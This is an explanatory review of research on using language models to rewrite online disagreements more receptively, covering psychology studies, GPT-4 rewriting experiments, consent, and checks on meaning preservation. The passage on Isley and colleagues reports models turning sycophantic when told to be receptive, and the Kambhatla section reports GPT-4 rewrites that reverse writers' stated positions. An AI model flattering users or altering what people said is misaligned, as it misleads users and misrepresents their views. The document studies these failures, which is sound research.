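# Using language models to make online replies more receptive: effects on persuasion and polarisation, and the ethics

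## What it means to rewrite a reply to be more receptive

A large language model can rewrite a curt or hostile reply to someone's post so that it still disagrees but shows more willingness to engage with the other person's view. Social psychologists call this quality of wording conversational receptiveness, and the new version is a receptive rewrite. The poster for *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan, 2024) gives an example. Under a post about natural disasters, one person comments, "We really need to do something about climate change." Another replies, "But climate change isn't real folks!" GPT-4's rewrite of the reply opens with "I understand you think we need to do something about climate change" and then disagrees, "but I don't think it's real."

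The wording of the reply matters to its writer, to the addressee whose comment it answers, and to the onlookers who read the thread. Both versions deny climate change, and the denial is equally false in each. The rewrite opens by restating the addressee's view and replaces "Folks", which was aimed at the onlookers, with "you". It also changes "isn't real" to "I don't think it's real", which reports an opinion instead of asserting a fact. That last change is slight, but it bears on meaning preservation, the degree to which a rewrite keeps the claims, stance and strength of commitment of the original.

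Interest in such rewriting comes partly from evidence that contact with opposing views online can make division worse. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following an automated Twitter account that retweeted political voices from the other side. The Republicans became more conservative, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale at the most cautious estimate, while the Democrats' shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The retweets came from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts rather than from hostile strangers, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether a better tone would have prevented the effect.

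### How a model produces a rewrite

A language model generates text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. To rewrite a reply, a program gives the model an instruction along with the reply and usually the comment it answers, and the model continues that text with a new reply. Because the model writes new sentences rather than correcting parts of the old ones, as a spelling checker does, the procedure doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

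The software that uses the model to rewrite messages can be very simple. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an experimental platform for settling small legal disputes online. The platform scans each message for inflammatory words and sends any message containing them to GPT-4, with a short instruction to keep the content but make it "less confrontational". In one example, a furious message about a neglected water leak ends with a threat to go to court. The rewritten message expresses hope for a solution "before considering legal action". The threat is still there, but a recipient could more easily overlook it.

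Kambhatla and colleagues gave GPT-4 more guidance. Each instruction named and defined one of six strategies for showing receptiveness, and included five examples of a comment, a reply and a rewritten reply. When the researchers asked for "agreement", the model tended to agree with the comment even where the original reply had said the opposite. Changing the phrase to "compromise and agreement" helped, but the model still reversed the meaning of some replies. For example, it rewrote a reply asserting that Democrats hate America as a statement that Democrats and Republicans both love the country. In the climate example, the same fault would produce a reply that accepts climate change, which is a better belief but not one the writer holds.

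### Politeness, agreement and the removal of toxic language

*Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) defines conversational receptiveness as using language that communicates a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. An algorithm can estimate it from the words of a reply. Dispositional receptiveness is a trait of the person, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. *Receptiveness to Opposing Views* (Minson and Chen, 2022) describes it as a willingness to seek out, consider and evaluate contrary opinions in a fairly impartial way. A rewriter changes only the words, so the climate denier's rewritten reply will open with "I understand" even if the denier has no interest in the commenter's reasons.

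The gap between wording and state of mind also exists without language models. Yeomans and colleagues studied government executives discussing contentious policies. Executives whose partners rated them as more receptive were also seen as better teammates and advisers, but the executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not track these judgements. People are evidently poor judges of how receptive they sound, which is one practical argument for outside help with wording.

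A guide from Northwestern University says that receptiveness is about making the other person feel heard and "isn't about being polite". A polite version of the climate reply might be "With respect, I'm afraid climate change isn't real", which doesn't show that the writer took in what the commenter said. The same guide recommends phrases of acknowledgement and hedges such as "perhaps", and advises against heavy use of "because" and "therefore", though neither word is impolite. Politeness and receptiveness do overlap. Kambhatla and colleagues start from politeness theory, which holds that people want others to appreciate them and not to impose on them, and that disagreement threatens both wishes. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, separated the elements in their tool, which offered writers one suggestion that restated the other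 person's point, one that affirmed the legitimacy of holding a different view, and one that was only more polite.

Confusing receptiveness with agreement has the most serious consequences. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a poem that a model would otherwise judge to be bad. A receptive answer can begin "I can understand why you like the poem" and then say that it has important flaws. If the answer begins the same way but then calls the poem excellent, the model has given up its judgement to please the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Because both answers open with the same words, a reader cannot distinguish them by tone alone.

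Isley and colleagues also tested whether a model could change a comment's tone without changing its judgement. They chose comments that answered "yes" on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them to be more receptive. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9 percent of cases. However, the verdict is only right or wrong, so a rewrite could keep it while assigning less blame.

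When a model gives its own advice, however, telling it to be more receptive can make it defer to the user. Isley and colleagues compared a model's answer to a story told from the user's side with its answer to the same story told neutrally. They scored the difference so that 0.5 meant no tilt and anything higher meant deference to the user. Simply instructing Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, but the score was 0.48 when the model wrote its answer first and then reworded it. Rewriting a person's reply resembles this safer procedure, because the position is already written before the model changes the tone.

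Removing toxic language is also different from making a reply receptive. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, had a model rephrase toxic political tweets in milder terms. The average toxicity score fell from 0.71 to 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1 that roughly reflects the share of users who would find a message toxic. But removing insults doesn't add an acknowledgement, and the climate reply is dismissive without containing any insult to remove. A reply can also acknowledge someone's view and still be abusive. One of the sample rewrites that Kambhatla and colleagues wrote by hand to guide GPT-4 thanks the addressee for their perspective and then tells them that certain British politicians probably wouldn't care if they died in a fire.

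### Where the machine stands, and who consents

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system drafts, edits or explains the messages. Following Hancock and colleagues, *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) describes such a system by its magnitude, or how much it changes a message, and its autonomy, or how far it acts without the sender's supervision. Two tools could produce the same rewrite of the climate reply but differ greatly in autonomy, depending on when each acts between the writer typing the reply and the reader seeing it.

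A model can suggest rewordings and let the writer decide what to send. Argyle and colleagues used such a tool in live chats between Americans who disagreed about gun regulation. It intercepted a message before it went out and proposed three rewordings, and the writer could send one of them, edit one, or send the original. Westermann and colleagues considered passing GPT-4's version straight to the other party, but chose to offer it to the writer first to leave the writer in control. The writer therefore consents to each message, but nobody asks the addressee, who may take the considerate phrasing for the writer's own effort.

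A writer who accepts a model's rewrite may not have knowingly consented to every change in it. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), participants accepted a model's constructive rewrites of their comments 62 percent of the time, and a manual review found 12 instances (12.7 percent) in which the model had changed the person's original opinion. Some participants noticed and complained that the new text was too moderate, but a person in a hurry might miss the change.

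Habibi and colleagues propose that platforms replace toxic posts with rephrased versions instead of deleting them. They tested this on stored tweets, not on a live site. All readers would see the new text under the writer's name. The writer would have consented, at most, by accepting the site's terms of use, and readers would have no say. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this intrusive or manipulative. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest a milder approach, in which a moderator offers the writer a rewrite of a comment that the site would otherwise remove. The writer can then choose, but not very freely, because the alternative is deletion.

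Software can change a reply on the reader's screen alone, so that everyone else still sees the original. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, built a browser extension that alters what one person sees, based on that person's description of what distresses them, and marks whatever it has altered. They designed it for people with phobias, trauma and similar sensitivities, and suggest that the same method could soften hostile political posts. The reader consents to the changes, but the post's writer is not consulted, and Rashed and Jahanbakhsh leave open when such a change is a respectful accommodation and when it distorts what the writer meant. In a live argument, the change could also cause confusion. If the climate commenter's browser displayed a receptive version of the denier's "isn't real folks!", the commenter might thank the denier for listening,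 and the denier would not know what the commenter had read.

### Five outcomes that do not move together

People who hope that receptive rewriting will "work" may have quite different results in mind.

| Outcome | Whose response | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| How the reply comes across | Any reader | Ratings of the text, for instance whether it provokes anger or curiosity |
| How the addressee answers | The addressee | The wording of the next message, or whether it contains a personal attack |
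| Affective polarisation | Members of political groups | The gap between warmth towards one's own side and warmth towards the other |
| Issue polarisation | Members of political groups | The distance between people's positions on a policy question |
| Persuasion | The addressee or an onlooker | Movement towards the writer's position |

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Kambhatla and colleagues paid crowd workers to compare original replies with rewrites, but none of those workers had written the comment under dispute. Isley and colleagues asked participants which of two answers the person seeking advice would be more likely to listen to, so the study collected predictions of behaviour but didn't observe it. Yeomans and colleagues found that people saw messages following a recipe for receptiveness as more persuasive, but a reader can call an argument persuasive and still disagree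 with it.

The addressee's later behaviour is firmer evidence. Yeomans and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. The title of a later paper, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, includes the stronger claim that the style passes from one person to the other. Neither result would show that the addressee now thinks better of the writer's political side, because people can easily be civil to one reasonable opponent and regard that opponent as an exception.

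Argyle and colleagues came closer to testing this wider attitude in the gun-regulation chats, where they measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to grant political opponents the same respect and right to argue that one wants for oneself. The partners of people who received rewording suggestions reported better conversations and more reciprocity towards opponents in general. Their views on gun policy changed no more than those of people in chats without the tool, as the researchers had predicted and wanted. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no lasting effect.

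Talking with a chatbot can reduce polarisation without changing people's positions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 US adults discuss an issue with a chatbot that posed as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. They varied the chatbot's party and stance, not how receptive its wording was. After talking with a chatbot that posed as a member of the opposing party but agreed with them, people showed 11 percent less affective polarisation than the average before the conversations. They also showed 19 percent less perceived issue polarisation, meaning the distance they believed separated the parties' positions. Their own positions did not shift. Most of the effects had gone when Kim and colleagues surveyed participants again at least four weeks later.

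Affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, also fell among people whose chatbot belonged to their own party but disagreed with them. It fell mainly because they felt colder towards their own side. Participants also found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, even though such conversations can reduce polarisation.

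Unlike the other outcomes, persuasion has a value that depends on who is right. If the receptive version of the climate reply persuaded the commenter, issue polarisation between the two would fall because the commenter had given up a true belief. If it persuaded only onlookers who already doubted climate change, the camps would move further apart.

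## Studies of receptive language between people

### From a questionnaire to an algorithm

The research on receptive wording grew out of an 18-item questionnaire that Minson, Chen and Tinsley introduced in *Why Won't You Listen to Me?* (2020). It asks people how they deal with views they oppose. The items fall into four factors, or groups of questions that people tend to answer similarly. People with high scores were more willing to take in information from US senators of the opposing party, and reported that their minds wandered less during a speech they disagreed with. They also judged arguments for and against their own position more impartially. Liberal voters with high scores were more likely to watch President Trump's inaugural address and gave more balanced assessments of it.

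People in an argument can judge these habits only from what their opponent writes or says. Yeomans and colleagues therefore had people read a message from someone who disagreed with them and rate its writer on an adapted version of the scale. Other researchers have since used the same scale to rate machine rewrites.

Yeomans gave figures for these studies in a conference summary in Cohen, Dorison and colleagues (2020), *The Art and Science of Disagreeing*. In the first study, 1,102 people wrote responses to a statement they disagreed with, on one of two controversial issues, and 1,322 people with opposing views rated how receptive the writers had been. Software counted features such as hedges and negations in each response, and a machine-learning model estimated which features predicted the ratings. Given two responses, the model picked the one that raters found more receptive 66.8 percent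 of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for a single human rater and 50 percent for guessing. The model did about as well on a topic that wasn't in its training data.

The algorithm is therefore as good as a person at this task, but people agree only loosely about what sounds receptive. A high score means that opponents will, on average, find a message receptive. It is much less reliable for predicting how one particular recipient will react.

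In the second study, Yeomans and colleagues applied the algorithm to real conversations. They paired 238 senior state and local government executives who disagreed about a policy and had each pair discuss it in writing for about 20 minutes. Partners' ratings of an executive's receptiveness correlated at 0.29 with their trust in that executive and willingness to work together. The algorithm's score predicted the same outcomes a little less well, at 0.23, so measured wording accounted for about 5 percent of the variation. Executives' ratings of their own receptiveness correlated with their partners' ratings of it at only 0.05.

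For the third study, Yeomans and colleagues used a dataset of Wikipedia discussions from *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018). It contains 585 threads that ended in a personal attack, each matched to a thread that stayed civil. According to the researchers' own Scientific American piece, *The Right Way to Talk across Divides*, the matched threads concerned the same Wikipedia article and were similar in length and date. Low receptiveness early in a thread predicted with 59.9 percent accuracy which editors would later be attacked, and with 54.3 percent accuracy which would launch an attack. People who read the openings of such paired threads can tell which one will turn nasty 72 percent of the time, so the algorithm misses much of what a human reader notices. The researchers claim in the published abstract that receptiveness "forestalls" escalation, but they only observed the editors. An editor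 who is stubborn about the facts might write unreceptively but be attacked for the stubbornness.

Only the fourth study changed people's wording experimentally. Half of its 771 participants first learned a "receptiveness recipe" with four instructions: acknowledge the other person's points, hedge your own claims, avoid contradicting or explaining, and look for points of agreement. According to Scientific American, the training took about five minutes. Political opponents rated the trained writers as more receptive and were more willing to collaborate with them. The writers did not always expect this, and some were reluctant to use the technique.

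The abstract of the 2020 paper reports that readers saw messages by writers trained in the recipe as more persuasive. The Scientific American article goes further, reporting that the messages shifted readers' beliefs. The abstract's claim is safer to rely on, particularly because later experiments on vaccines found no advantage in persuasion.

Francesca Gino co-wrote the 2020 paper with four others. Many Co-Authors, an online project, collects information on where the data came from in every article Gino co-authored. It invited all 143 of her co-authors to supply details of the studies they had worked on, and it posts their answers as submitted, without vetting them. According to Yeomans's conference summary, the data, analysis code, materials and preregistrations for all the studies are publicly available.

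### Which words raise and lower the score

Yeomans, Minson and Collins, who wrote the 2020 paper with two others, updated its algorithm with Charles Dorison in *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, which a psychology journal accepted in 2024. The published original was trained on 543 texts, and the update used 2,860, rated by 5,454 people. Both the algorithm and the human raters did worse on this larger collection than before. The algorithm picked the more receptive of two texts 60.7 percent of the time, and individual raters agreed with the other raters 60.6 percent of the time. A model built to detect politeness scored 54.8 percent, which is some evidence that receptiveness and politeness differ.

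The updated algorithm uses ten features. Each has a coefficient, the amount the score rises or falls with each additional unit of the feature.

| Feature | Example wording | Uses per 100 words | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "I agree", "you are right" | 1.02 | 0.263 |
| Acknowledgement | "I understand", "I get" | 0.47 | 0.255 |
| Subjectivity | "I think", "in my opinion" | 0.76 | 0.047 |
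| Hedges | "sometimes", "maybe" | 1.97 | 0.037 |
| Positive emotion | "great", "not bad" | 3.23 | 0.029 |
| Reasoning | "because", "therefore" | 0.33 | -0.004 |
| Negative emotion | "terrible", "not good" | 4.45 | -0.006 |
| Disagreement | "I don't agree" | 0.16 | -0.023 |
| Limiting adverbs | "just", "only", "simply" | 0.39 | -0.053 |
| Negations | "did not", "never" | 1.80 | -0.071 |

The accepted manuscript swaps the examples for agreement and acknowledgement in its table, and also those for subjectivity and hedges. The table above follows the manuscript's running text, which gives "I understand" as an acknowledgement, as does an earlier abstract by Yeomans and colleagues. The swaps make little practical difference because the coefficients in each pair are close.

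A feature's importance depends on both its coefficient and how often people use it. Multiplying the two puts agreement first at 0.27, well ahead of negations at 0.13 and acknowledgement at 0.12. Reasoning words come last, so the popular advice to avoid "because" and "therefore" has very little support in the updated model.

In the climate exchange, the original reply ("But climate change isn't real folks!") contains one of the ten features, the negation "isn't", which lowers its score. The rewrite gains most from "I understand", since one acknowledgement outweighs three negations. The negation in "I don't think it's real" lowers the rewrite's score, though the same phrase may also raise it slightly as a marker of subjectivity. Changing "folks" to "you" has no effect, because the researchers removed the pronouns "I" and "you" from the model. The rewrite would clearly score higher, but the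 coefficients aren't enough to calculate a total for either reply, because the table has no baseline value and *R/receptiveness.R*, the public code that applies the original version of the model to new texts, doesn't show how it scales the counts.

### The HEAR formula

People who want to sound receptive often don't know which words to use. In the talk *Why Won't You Listen to Me?!*, Minson reports that people turn to politeness and formality when researchers simply tell them to sound more receptive. The government officials made a similar mistake when they judged themselves. Yeomans's analysis of their language showed that they gave weight to features such as titles and expressions of gratitude in their own messages, but judged their partners by different features.

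Minson shows two responses about policing to illustrate what raters reacted to. In one, at the 96th percentile for receptiveness, the writer grants that there is probably some truth in the other side's complaint, then argues from experience of the Ferguson riots that people can blow things out of proportion. In the other, at the 2nd percentile, the writer argues that hostility to the police leaves poor neighbourhoods without protection. Both writers defend the police and neither insults the addressee, but the low-scoring response reads like a short newspaper column, and nothing in it shows that its writer had read anyone else's view.

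Minson's remedy is a formula called HEAR, which people can learn quickly:

- **Hedge your claims**, for instance with "I think it's possible that".
- **Emphasise agreement**, as in "We are both concerned with".
- **Acknowledge other perspectives**, as in "I see your point".
- **Reframe to the positive**, as in "I really appreciate it when".

The last step replaces the 2020 recipe's instruction to avoid contradicting or explaining. One of Minson's example hedges, "This might happen because", even includes the reasoning word "because".

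Following the formula can require changing a reply's content as well as its tone. A HEAR version of the climate reply might run, "I see your point about the disasters, and we both want people to be safe. I think it's possible that climate change isn't real." The hedge turns a flat denial into a much weaker claim. The shared wish for safety wasn't in the original reply, although the writer probably has it. Reframing to the positive is harder still, because the reply is only a denial, and a positive version such as "I think the climate is stable" would assert something the writer didn't say. A person using HEAR can decide which concessions are sincere, but a model rewriting someone else's reply has to guess. The algorithm also gives agreement more weight than anything else, so a model optimised only for a high score would tend to repeat the reversals of meaning that Kambhatla and colleagues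 saw in GPT-4.

The researchers acknowledge that their ten features don't cover everything that makes a disagreement constructive, and other work in the 2020 symposium suggests two additions. Zhao, Caruso and Risen had pairs of strangers discuss their differences face to face. Some began their responses by thanking their partner and naming something valuable in the partner's view, while others only tried to show that they had understood it. The first approach produced a stronger sense of common ground. Dorison, Minson and Schweitzer had 590 college football fans read an argument from a supposed fan of a rival team. Those who then wrote follow-up questions for the rival were less angry than those who only read the argument, and about as calm as those who wrote counterarguments. This result doesn't show how the rival would have reacted to the questions.

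### Whether receptiveness spreads

A receptive reply might make the other person more receptive, or it might look like weakness and invite a more forceful attack. Minson and Chen argue that receptiveness emerges during an interaction and depends heavily on how the other person behaves. The transmission paper tested this in several settings, with 17,184 participants across all its studies. Its first study updated the algorithm.

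The second study used discussion forums from two online courses on American government and education policy. When a student's post was more receptive, comments from students who disagreed with it were also slightly more receptive (standardised coefficient 0.11). The coefficient fell to 0.06 after the researchers controlled for the tone of the rest of the thread and the commenter's usual style. Much of the apparent spread of receptiveness was therefore due to which topics people were discussing and who chose to comment.

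In the third study, the researchers returned to the conversations between government officials, who had not chosen their partners. Partners' levels of receptiveness were unrelated before they had read anything from each other, but converged over the five rounds. Officials who started out less receptive than their partners became more so, while those who started out more receptive barely changed. The researchers conclude that the more receptive person has more influence. That may be right, but receptiveness rose overall during the conversations, and people who score unusually low on a first measurement tend to score higher on the next. Together, these could produce the same pattern without the more receptive partner influencing the other. The growing similarity between partners is better evidence that they influenced each other.

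The fourth study, an experiment, provides the best evidence that receptiveness spreads. The researchers recruited 729 liberals and conservatives as writers and gave each a statement in which someone from the opposite side explained why that side's policies were best for the country. Before responding, about half of the writers learned four markers of receptiveness and were offered a chance of a $50 bonus for the most receptive messages. The others read about a newly discovered species of fish instead. Then 2,328 people from the opposing side, standing in for those who had written the original statements, read the responses and answered them. They did not know that any of the writers had been trained.

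Training made the writers' language far more receptive. People who read the trained writers' messages also replied more receptively than people who read the untrained writers' messages, but this effect was only about a seventh as large as the effect on the writers. The experiment does not support the fear that receptive language invites more aggressive replies.

The researchers also looked at how the style spread. In direct accommodation, one person copies a feature the other has used, such as hedging. In indirect accommodation, one person's use of a feature changes the other's use of a different one. For example, if the climate denier began with "I understand", the commenter might answer with fewer negations without saying "I understand" back. To separate the two, the researchers estimated the 100 relationships between the ten features in a message and the same ten in the answer. Direct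 accommodation accounted for 45 percent of the effect on the answers and indirect accommodation for 38 percent. The remaining 17 percent came from other changes in the writers' language.

The researchers read indirect accommodation as a sign that people were engaging with the other side's view rather than merely copying its phrases. Another possible explanation is that the trained writers, who had learned to look for common ground, conceded more and so left their readers less to contradict. The experiment didn't hold the writers' arguments constant, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from a better tone and how much from a milder position. This matters for machine rewriting because a rewrite is supposed to leave the position unchanged.

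### Opinions of the other side

Readers in the fourth study also rated both the writer and the wider group of people who shared the writer's ideology on a five-point scale for qualities such as trustworthiness and likeability. Untrained writers averaged 2.52 and trained writers 3.07. The rating of the wider group rose much less, from 2.17 to 2.25. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,787 new readers, who didn't have to write an answer, and found almost the same differences. The change in the wider group's rating was not statistically significant in the repeat alone, but it was when the researchers combined the two samples.

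One receptive message clearly changes what people think of its writer but has very little effect on what they think of the writer's side. Even after reading a message by a trained writer, people rated the opposing group well below the middle of the scale. The researchers collected these ratings immediately afterwards and did not check whether the effects lasted or changed how anyone behaved.

In the fifth study, 2,337 onlookers who shared the writer's politics read exchanges from the fourth study and rated the opponent who had replied. They thought slightly better of opponents who had replied to a trained writer, and of those opponents' side. Because the opponents had received no training, the researchers conclude that the benefit lasted into the next turn of the conversation. However, the onlookers had also read the trained writers' messages, and a pleasant exchange may have improved their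 opinion of everyone in it.

The researchers also found that agreement contributed most to the improvement in readers' ratings of the writer, explaining 27 percent of it, compared with 12.5 percent for acknowledgement. They suggest that people overestimate how much they disagree with the other side, and that hearing about a point of agreement corrects this mistake. If so, a rewrite that adds only "I understand" would miss much of the benefit, and any agreement a rewrite adds would need to be real.

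All of these exchanges were in writing, which may be the harder medium. In experiments that Schroeder describes in the 2020 symposium, strangers who strongly disagreed felt more understood and had less conflict when they spoke than when they wrote to each other, although most people expected to prefer writing. Speech lost this advantage when participants had to take turns recording and listening to statements, a delay that online replies usually have too. According to the transmission paper, work by Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans comparing the two media suggests that people are less receptive on average when writing, but that receptive language improves the outcome in both. If so, written replies have more room for improvement.

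### Persuasion and the vaccine conversations

In *Beyond persuasion*, Minson, Hagmann and Luo examined whether people changed their minds about a policy, which the transmission studies did not measure. They ran five preregistered experiments on COVID-19 vaccines, in which they randomly assigned supporters of vaccination either to training in receptiveness or to instructions to be as persuasive as possible. The supporters then addressed vaccine-hesitant people in written messages and, in one experiment, in live 15-minute conversations.

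The trained supporters were as persuasive as those who had concentrated on persuading, and the hesitant participants found them more reasonable and trustworthy and became more interested in hearing their views on other topics. The trained supporters also thought better of their untrained counterparts. In a separate experiment, participants learned about receptiveness and then imagined discussing vaccines with an opponent who had learned the same thing. Their willingness to have such a conversation rose by 50 percent.

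Minson claims in her talk that receptive language persuades better than straight argument, but the vaccine experiments support a weaker claim. Trying to sound receptive did not make people less persuasive, even compared with those whose only task was to persuade. In the live conversations, the trained supporters were told to be persuasive as well as receptive, so they were still arguing their case. These results give someone who wants to correct a false belief a reason to use receptive wording, though the main gain would be another conversation rather than a faster change of mind.

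### Limits and costs

HEAR's advice to reframe to the positive may not extend to how people state their position. "I support gun rights" and "I oppose gun bans" express much the same view. In five experiments with 5,921 participants, people expected opponents to be more receptive when they stated what they supported, but opponents were more receptive when they stated what they opposed. A statement of opposition clashes less with an opponent's values than a statement of support, which puts forward values the opponent doesn't share. Readers who already shared the writer's values were more receptive to statements of support. A model that changed every "I oppose" to "I support" to sound positive might therefore make a reply less welcome to its addressee and more welcome to the writer's own side.

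The writer's own side can also object to receptiveness itself. In seven main studies with 5,286 participants, Hussein and Wheeler examined how Americans judge people who engage with opposing political views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation*, people admired members of their own party for listening to a contrary view when it came from a fellow member or from someone whose party they didn't know, but thought less of them for listening when it came from a member of the opposing party. Stafford notes in *The costs of being open-minded* that even following the wrong social media account could set off this reaction.

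These studies concerned people who listened to or sought out the other side, whereas someone who replies "I understand, but I don't think it's real" is still openly disagreeing, which may protect them from their own side's disapproval. But people on the writer's own side can also read a reply on a public thread, and some may take "I understand" as a sign of disloyalty. The transmission experiments don't settle this because they didn't measure what the writer's own side thought of the writer. The onlookers in the fifth study shared the writer's politics, but they rated only the opponent who had answered.

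## Building a rewriter and having readers rate its output

The people in these studies chose their own words after a few minutes of training. To have a model rewrite other people's replies, someone has to give it the same advice as instructions and then check its rewrites. Kambhatla and colleagues did both with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so their error rates are for a model several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026.

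Researchers had already built programs that rewrite text to fit an idea from social science. *Politeness Transfer* (Madaan et al., 2020) made text polite. *ENTRUST* (Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan, 2021) rewrote arguments from a Reddit debating forum to make them more trustworthy, in the sense of non-partisan and free of appeals to fear. *Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing* (Ziems et al., 2022) made pessimistic tweets more hopeful. Unlike politeness or hopefulness, the receptiveness of a reply depends on the comment it answers, so GPT-4 needed both texts as input.

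### Six strategies

In politeness theory, positive face is the wish to be appreciated and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. Kambhatla and colleagues chose six strategies that earlier research had linked to protecting face or to seeming receptive. In one of the handwritten samples they gave GPT-4, a commenter who had been ready to vote for Joe Biden says a proposed gun law might dissuade them. Another user tells them not to be a single-issue voter, calling that "an absolutely ridiculous position to hold".

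| Strategy | Why it might help | How the sample rewrite begins |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Softens the claim and leaves the reader free to differ (negative face) | "Perhaps being a single issue voter is not the best position" |
| Elaboration | Repeats the other person's point or asks about it, which delays the disagreement (negative face) and shows interest | "I think you're saying that the one issue of gun legislation" |
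| Acknowledgement | Shows understanding and validates the other person's feelings (positive face) | "I would feel the same way if gun legislation was an important issue" |
| Grounding | Points to beliefs or assumptions that both people share | "I also think certain issues are more important than others" |
| Gratitude | Makes the writer seem more trustworthy | "Thank you for sharing your view" |
| Agreement | Grants a point first, in the form "yes, but", which delays and softens the disagreement | "I agree that gun legislation is an important issue" |

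Beyond changing the opening, the samples also weaken the writer's claim. In five of the six, the position that the writer called "absolutely ridiculous" becomes merely not the best one, and four of them introduce this judgement with "I don't think". The researchers noticed that GPT-4 often added hedges when they had asked for a different strategy. GPT-4 probably learned from these samples to weaken claims whatever the strategy.

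### From Reddit threads to 16,600 rewrites

The researchers took pairs of comments and replies from an existing collection of Reddit discussions, choosing only pairs labelled as disagreements. The pairs came from forums about Democrats, Republicans, climate change and Black Lives Matter. The researchers limited each comment and each reply to 30 words, because longer texts had tired the raters in a trial run. This was slightly below the collection's averages of 36 words for comments and 33 for replies.

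They also dropped any reply that the Perspective toxicity classifier scored above 0.9, because GPT-4 usually couldn't clean up such replies without changing their meaning. One reply that scored 0.97 consisted only of an insult calling a president's supporters mindless idiots, so removing the insult would have left nothing to rewrite. The results therefore don't cover the replies that moderators would probably most want to change.

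The instructions to GPT-4 defined hedging, for instance, as "adding words or phrases that soften the force of a statement". They also limited each rewrite to 30 words, so adding "I understand your point about" to a 30-word reply meant cutting part of its original argument.

For comparison, GPT-4 also produced two baseline versions of every reply. One instruction asked only for a paraphrase, and the other asked for a more receptive reply without saying how. With about 2,000 pairs and eight versions of each reply, this made 16,600 rewrites. The baselines were at a disadvantage because their instructions contained no worked examples, while each strategy's instructions had five. If the strategies do better than the plain request for receptiveness, we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the social science and how much from the examples. A fairer test would have given the plain request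 five handwritten examples too.

Kambhatla and colleagues then examined the three-word phrases GPT-4 had added. Most strategies had distinctive phrases. "Thank you for" appeared almost only in the gratitude rewrites, and "I also believe" almost only in the grounding ones. Agreement was less distinct, because one of its most common additions, "I understand your", was also the most common addition for acknowledgement. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 acknowledged the commenter's view when the original reply contained no agreement to bring out. This is safer than inventing a concession, but it means that the ratings for "agreement" partly measure acknowledgement.

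### What the automatic checks detect and miss

Text style transfer is the general task of changing how a text sounds. According to the overview *Text Style Transfer* (2024), a good rewrite should have the intended style, keep the original meaning and read naturally. Kambhatla and colleagues used three automatic methods to check whether rewrites kept the original meaning. They measured how many short word sequences a rewrite shared with the original. They also used a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured how close the two lists were. The third method was a classifier that judges whether one text contradicts another.

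On the embedding measure, where higher means more similar, rewrites that followed a strategy scored between 0.61 and 0.76, and the paraphrases scored 0.59. The strategies scored higher because the researchers compared each rewrite with the comment and the original reply joined together. When they compared it with the reply alone, both baselines scored higher than the strategies. In the climate example, the phrase "we need to do something about climate change" would raise the joint score even though it comes from the commenter, not the denier. High scores on this measure show that the rewrites respond to the comment, which is useful, but not that they preserve the reply's meaning.

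Embedding similarity has a more general weakness. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a test of 500 rewrites to see whether such measures can distinguish changes in style from changes in content. For each original sentence, they made one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed close to the original wording but contained an error. One of the rewrites with an error turned a sentence about the Chinese president having lunch with the Brazilian president into a cheerful sentence about lunch with the Brazilian first lady.

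On the new test, embedding similarity barely correlated with people's judgements of whether a rewrite kept the original's content (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). It had averaged 0.62 on older collections. Pauli and colleagues think this was because the bad rewrites in those collections also happened to look unlike their originals. A large language model that was told the intended style and asked to score how well the content was kept reached 0.82 on the new test. People building a rewriter now have a much better check than the one used on GPT-4's rewrites.

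The study's most reassuring result came from the contradiction classifier, which flagged between 1.3 percent (hedging) and 2.8 percent (gratitude) of the strategy rewrites, compared with 5 percent for the plain request and 1 percent for paraphrases. Definitions and examples therefore seem to have kept GPT-4 closer to the writer's position than the word "receptive" alone did. Still, at these rates about 260 of the roughly 12,450 strategy rewrites would be contradictions, and a busy forum using the rewriter would soon produce as many.

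The true number is probably higher. Kambhatla and colleagues print all six rewrites of the reply asserting that Democrats hate America, and every one abandons or rejects that claim. They present these as general examples, separately from their list of contradictions that the classifier found. In another reply, the writer tells a white commenter whose family had been poor farm workers, "You and your entire family are automatically privileged." In the elaboration rewrite, the writer attributes their own claim to the commenter and then says, "I don't agree with that."

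The classifier also makes the opposite mistake of flagging rewrites that stay close to the writer's point. One writer complained that people scold children for swearing but ignore adults who do it. The classifier flagged a rewrite that said adults should meet a higher standard than children and that cursing is wrong at any age.

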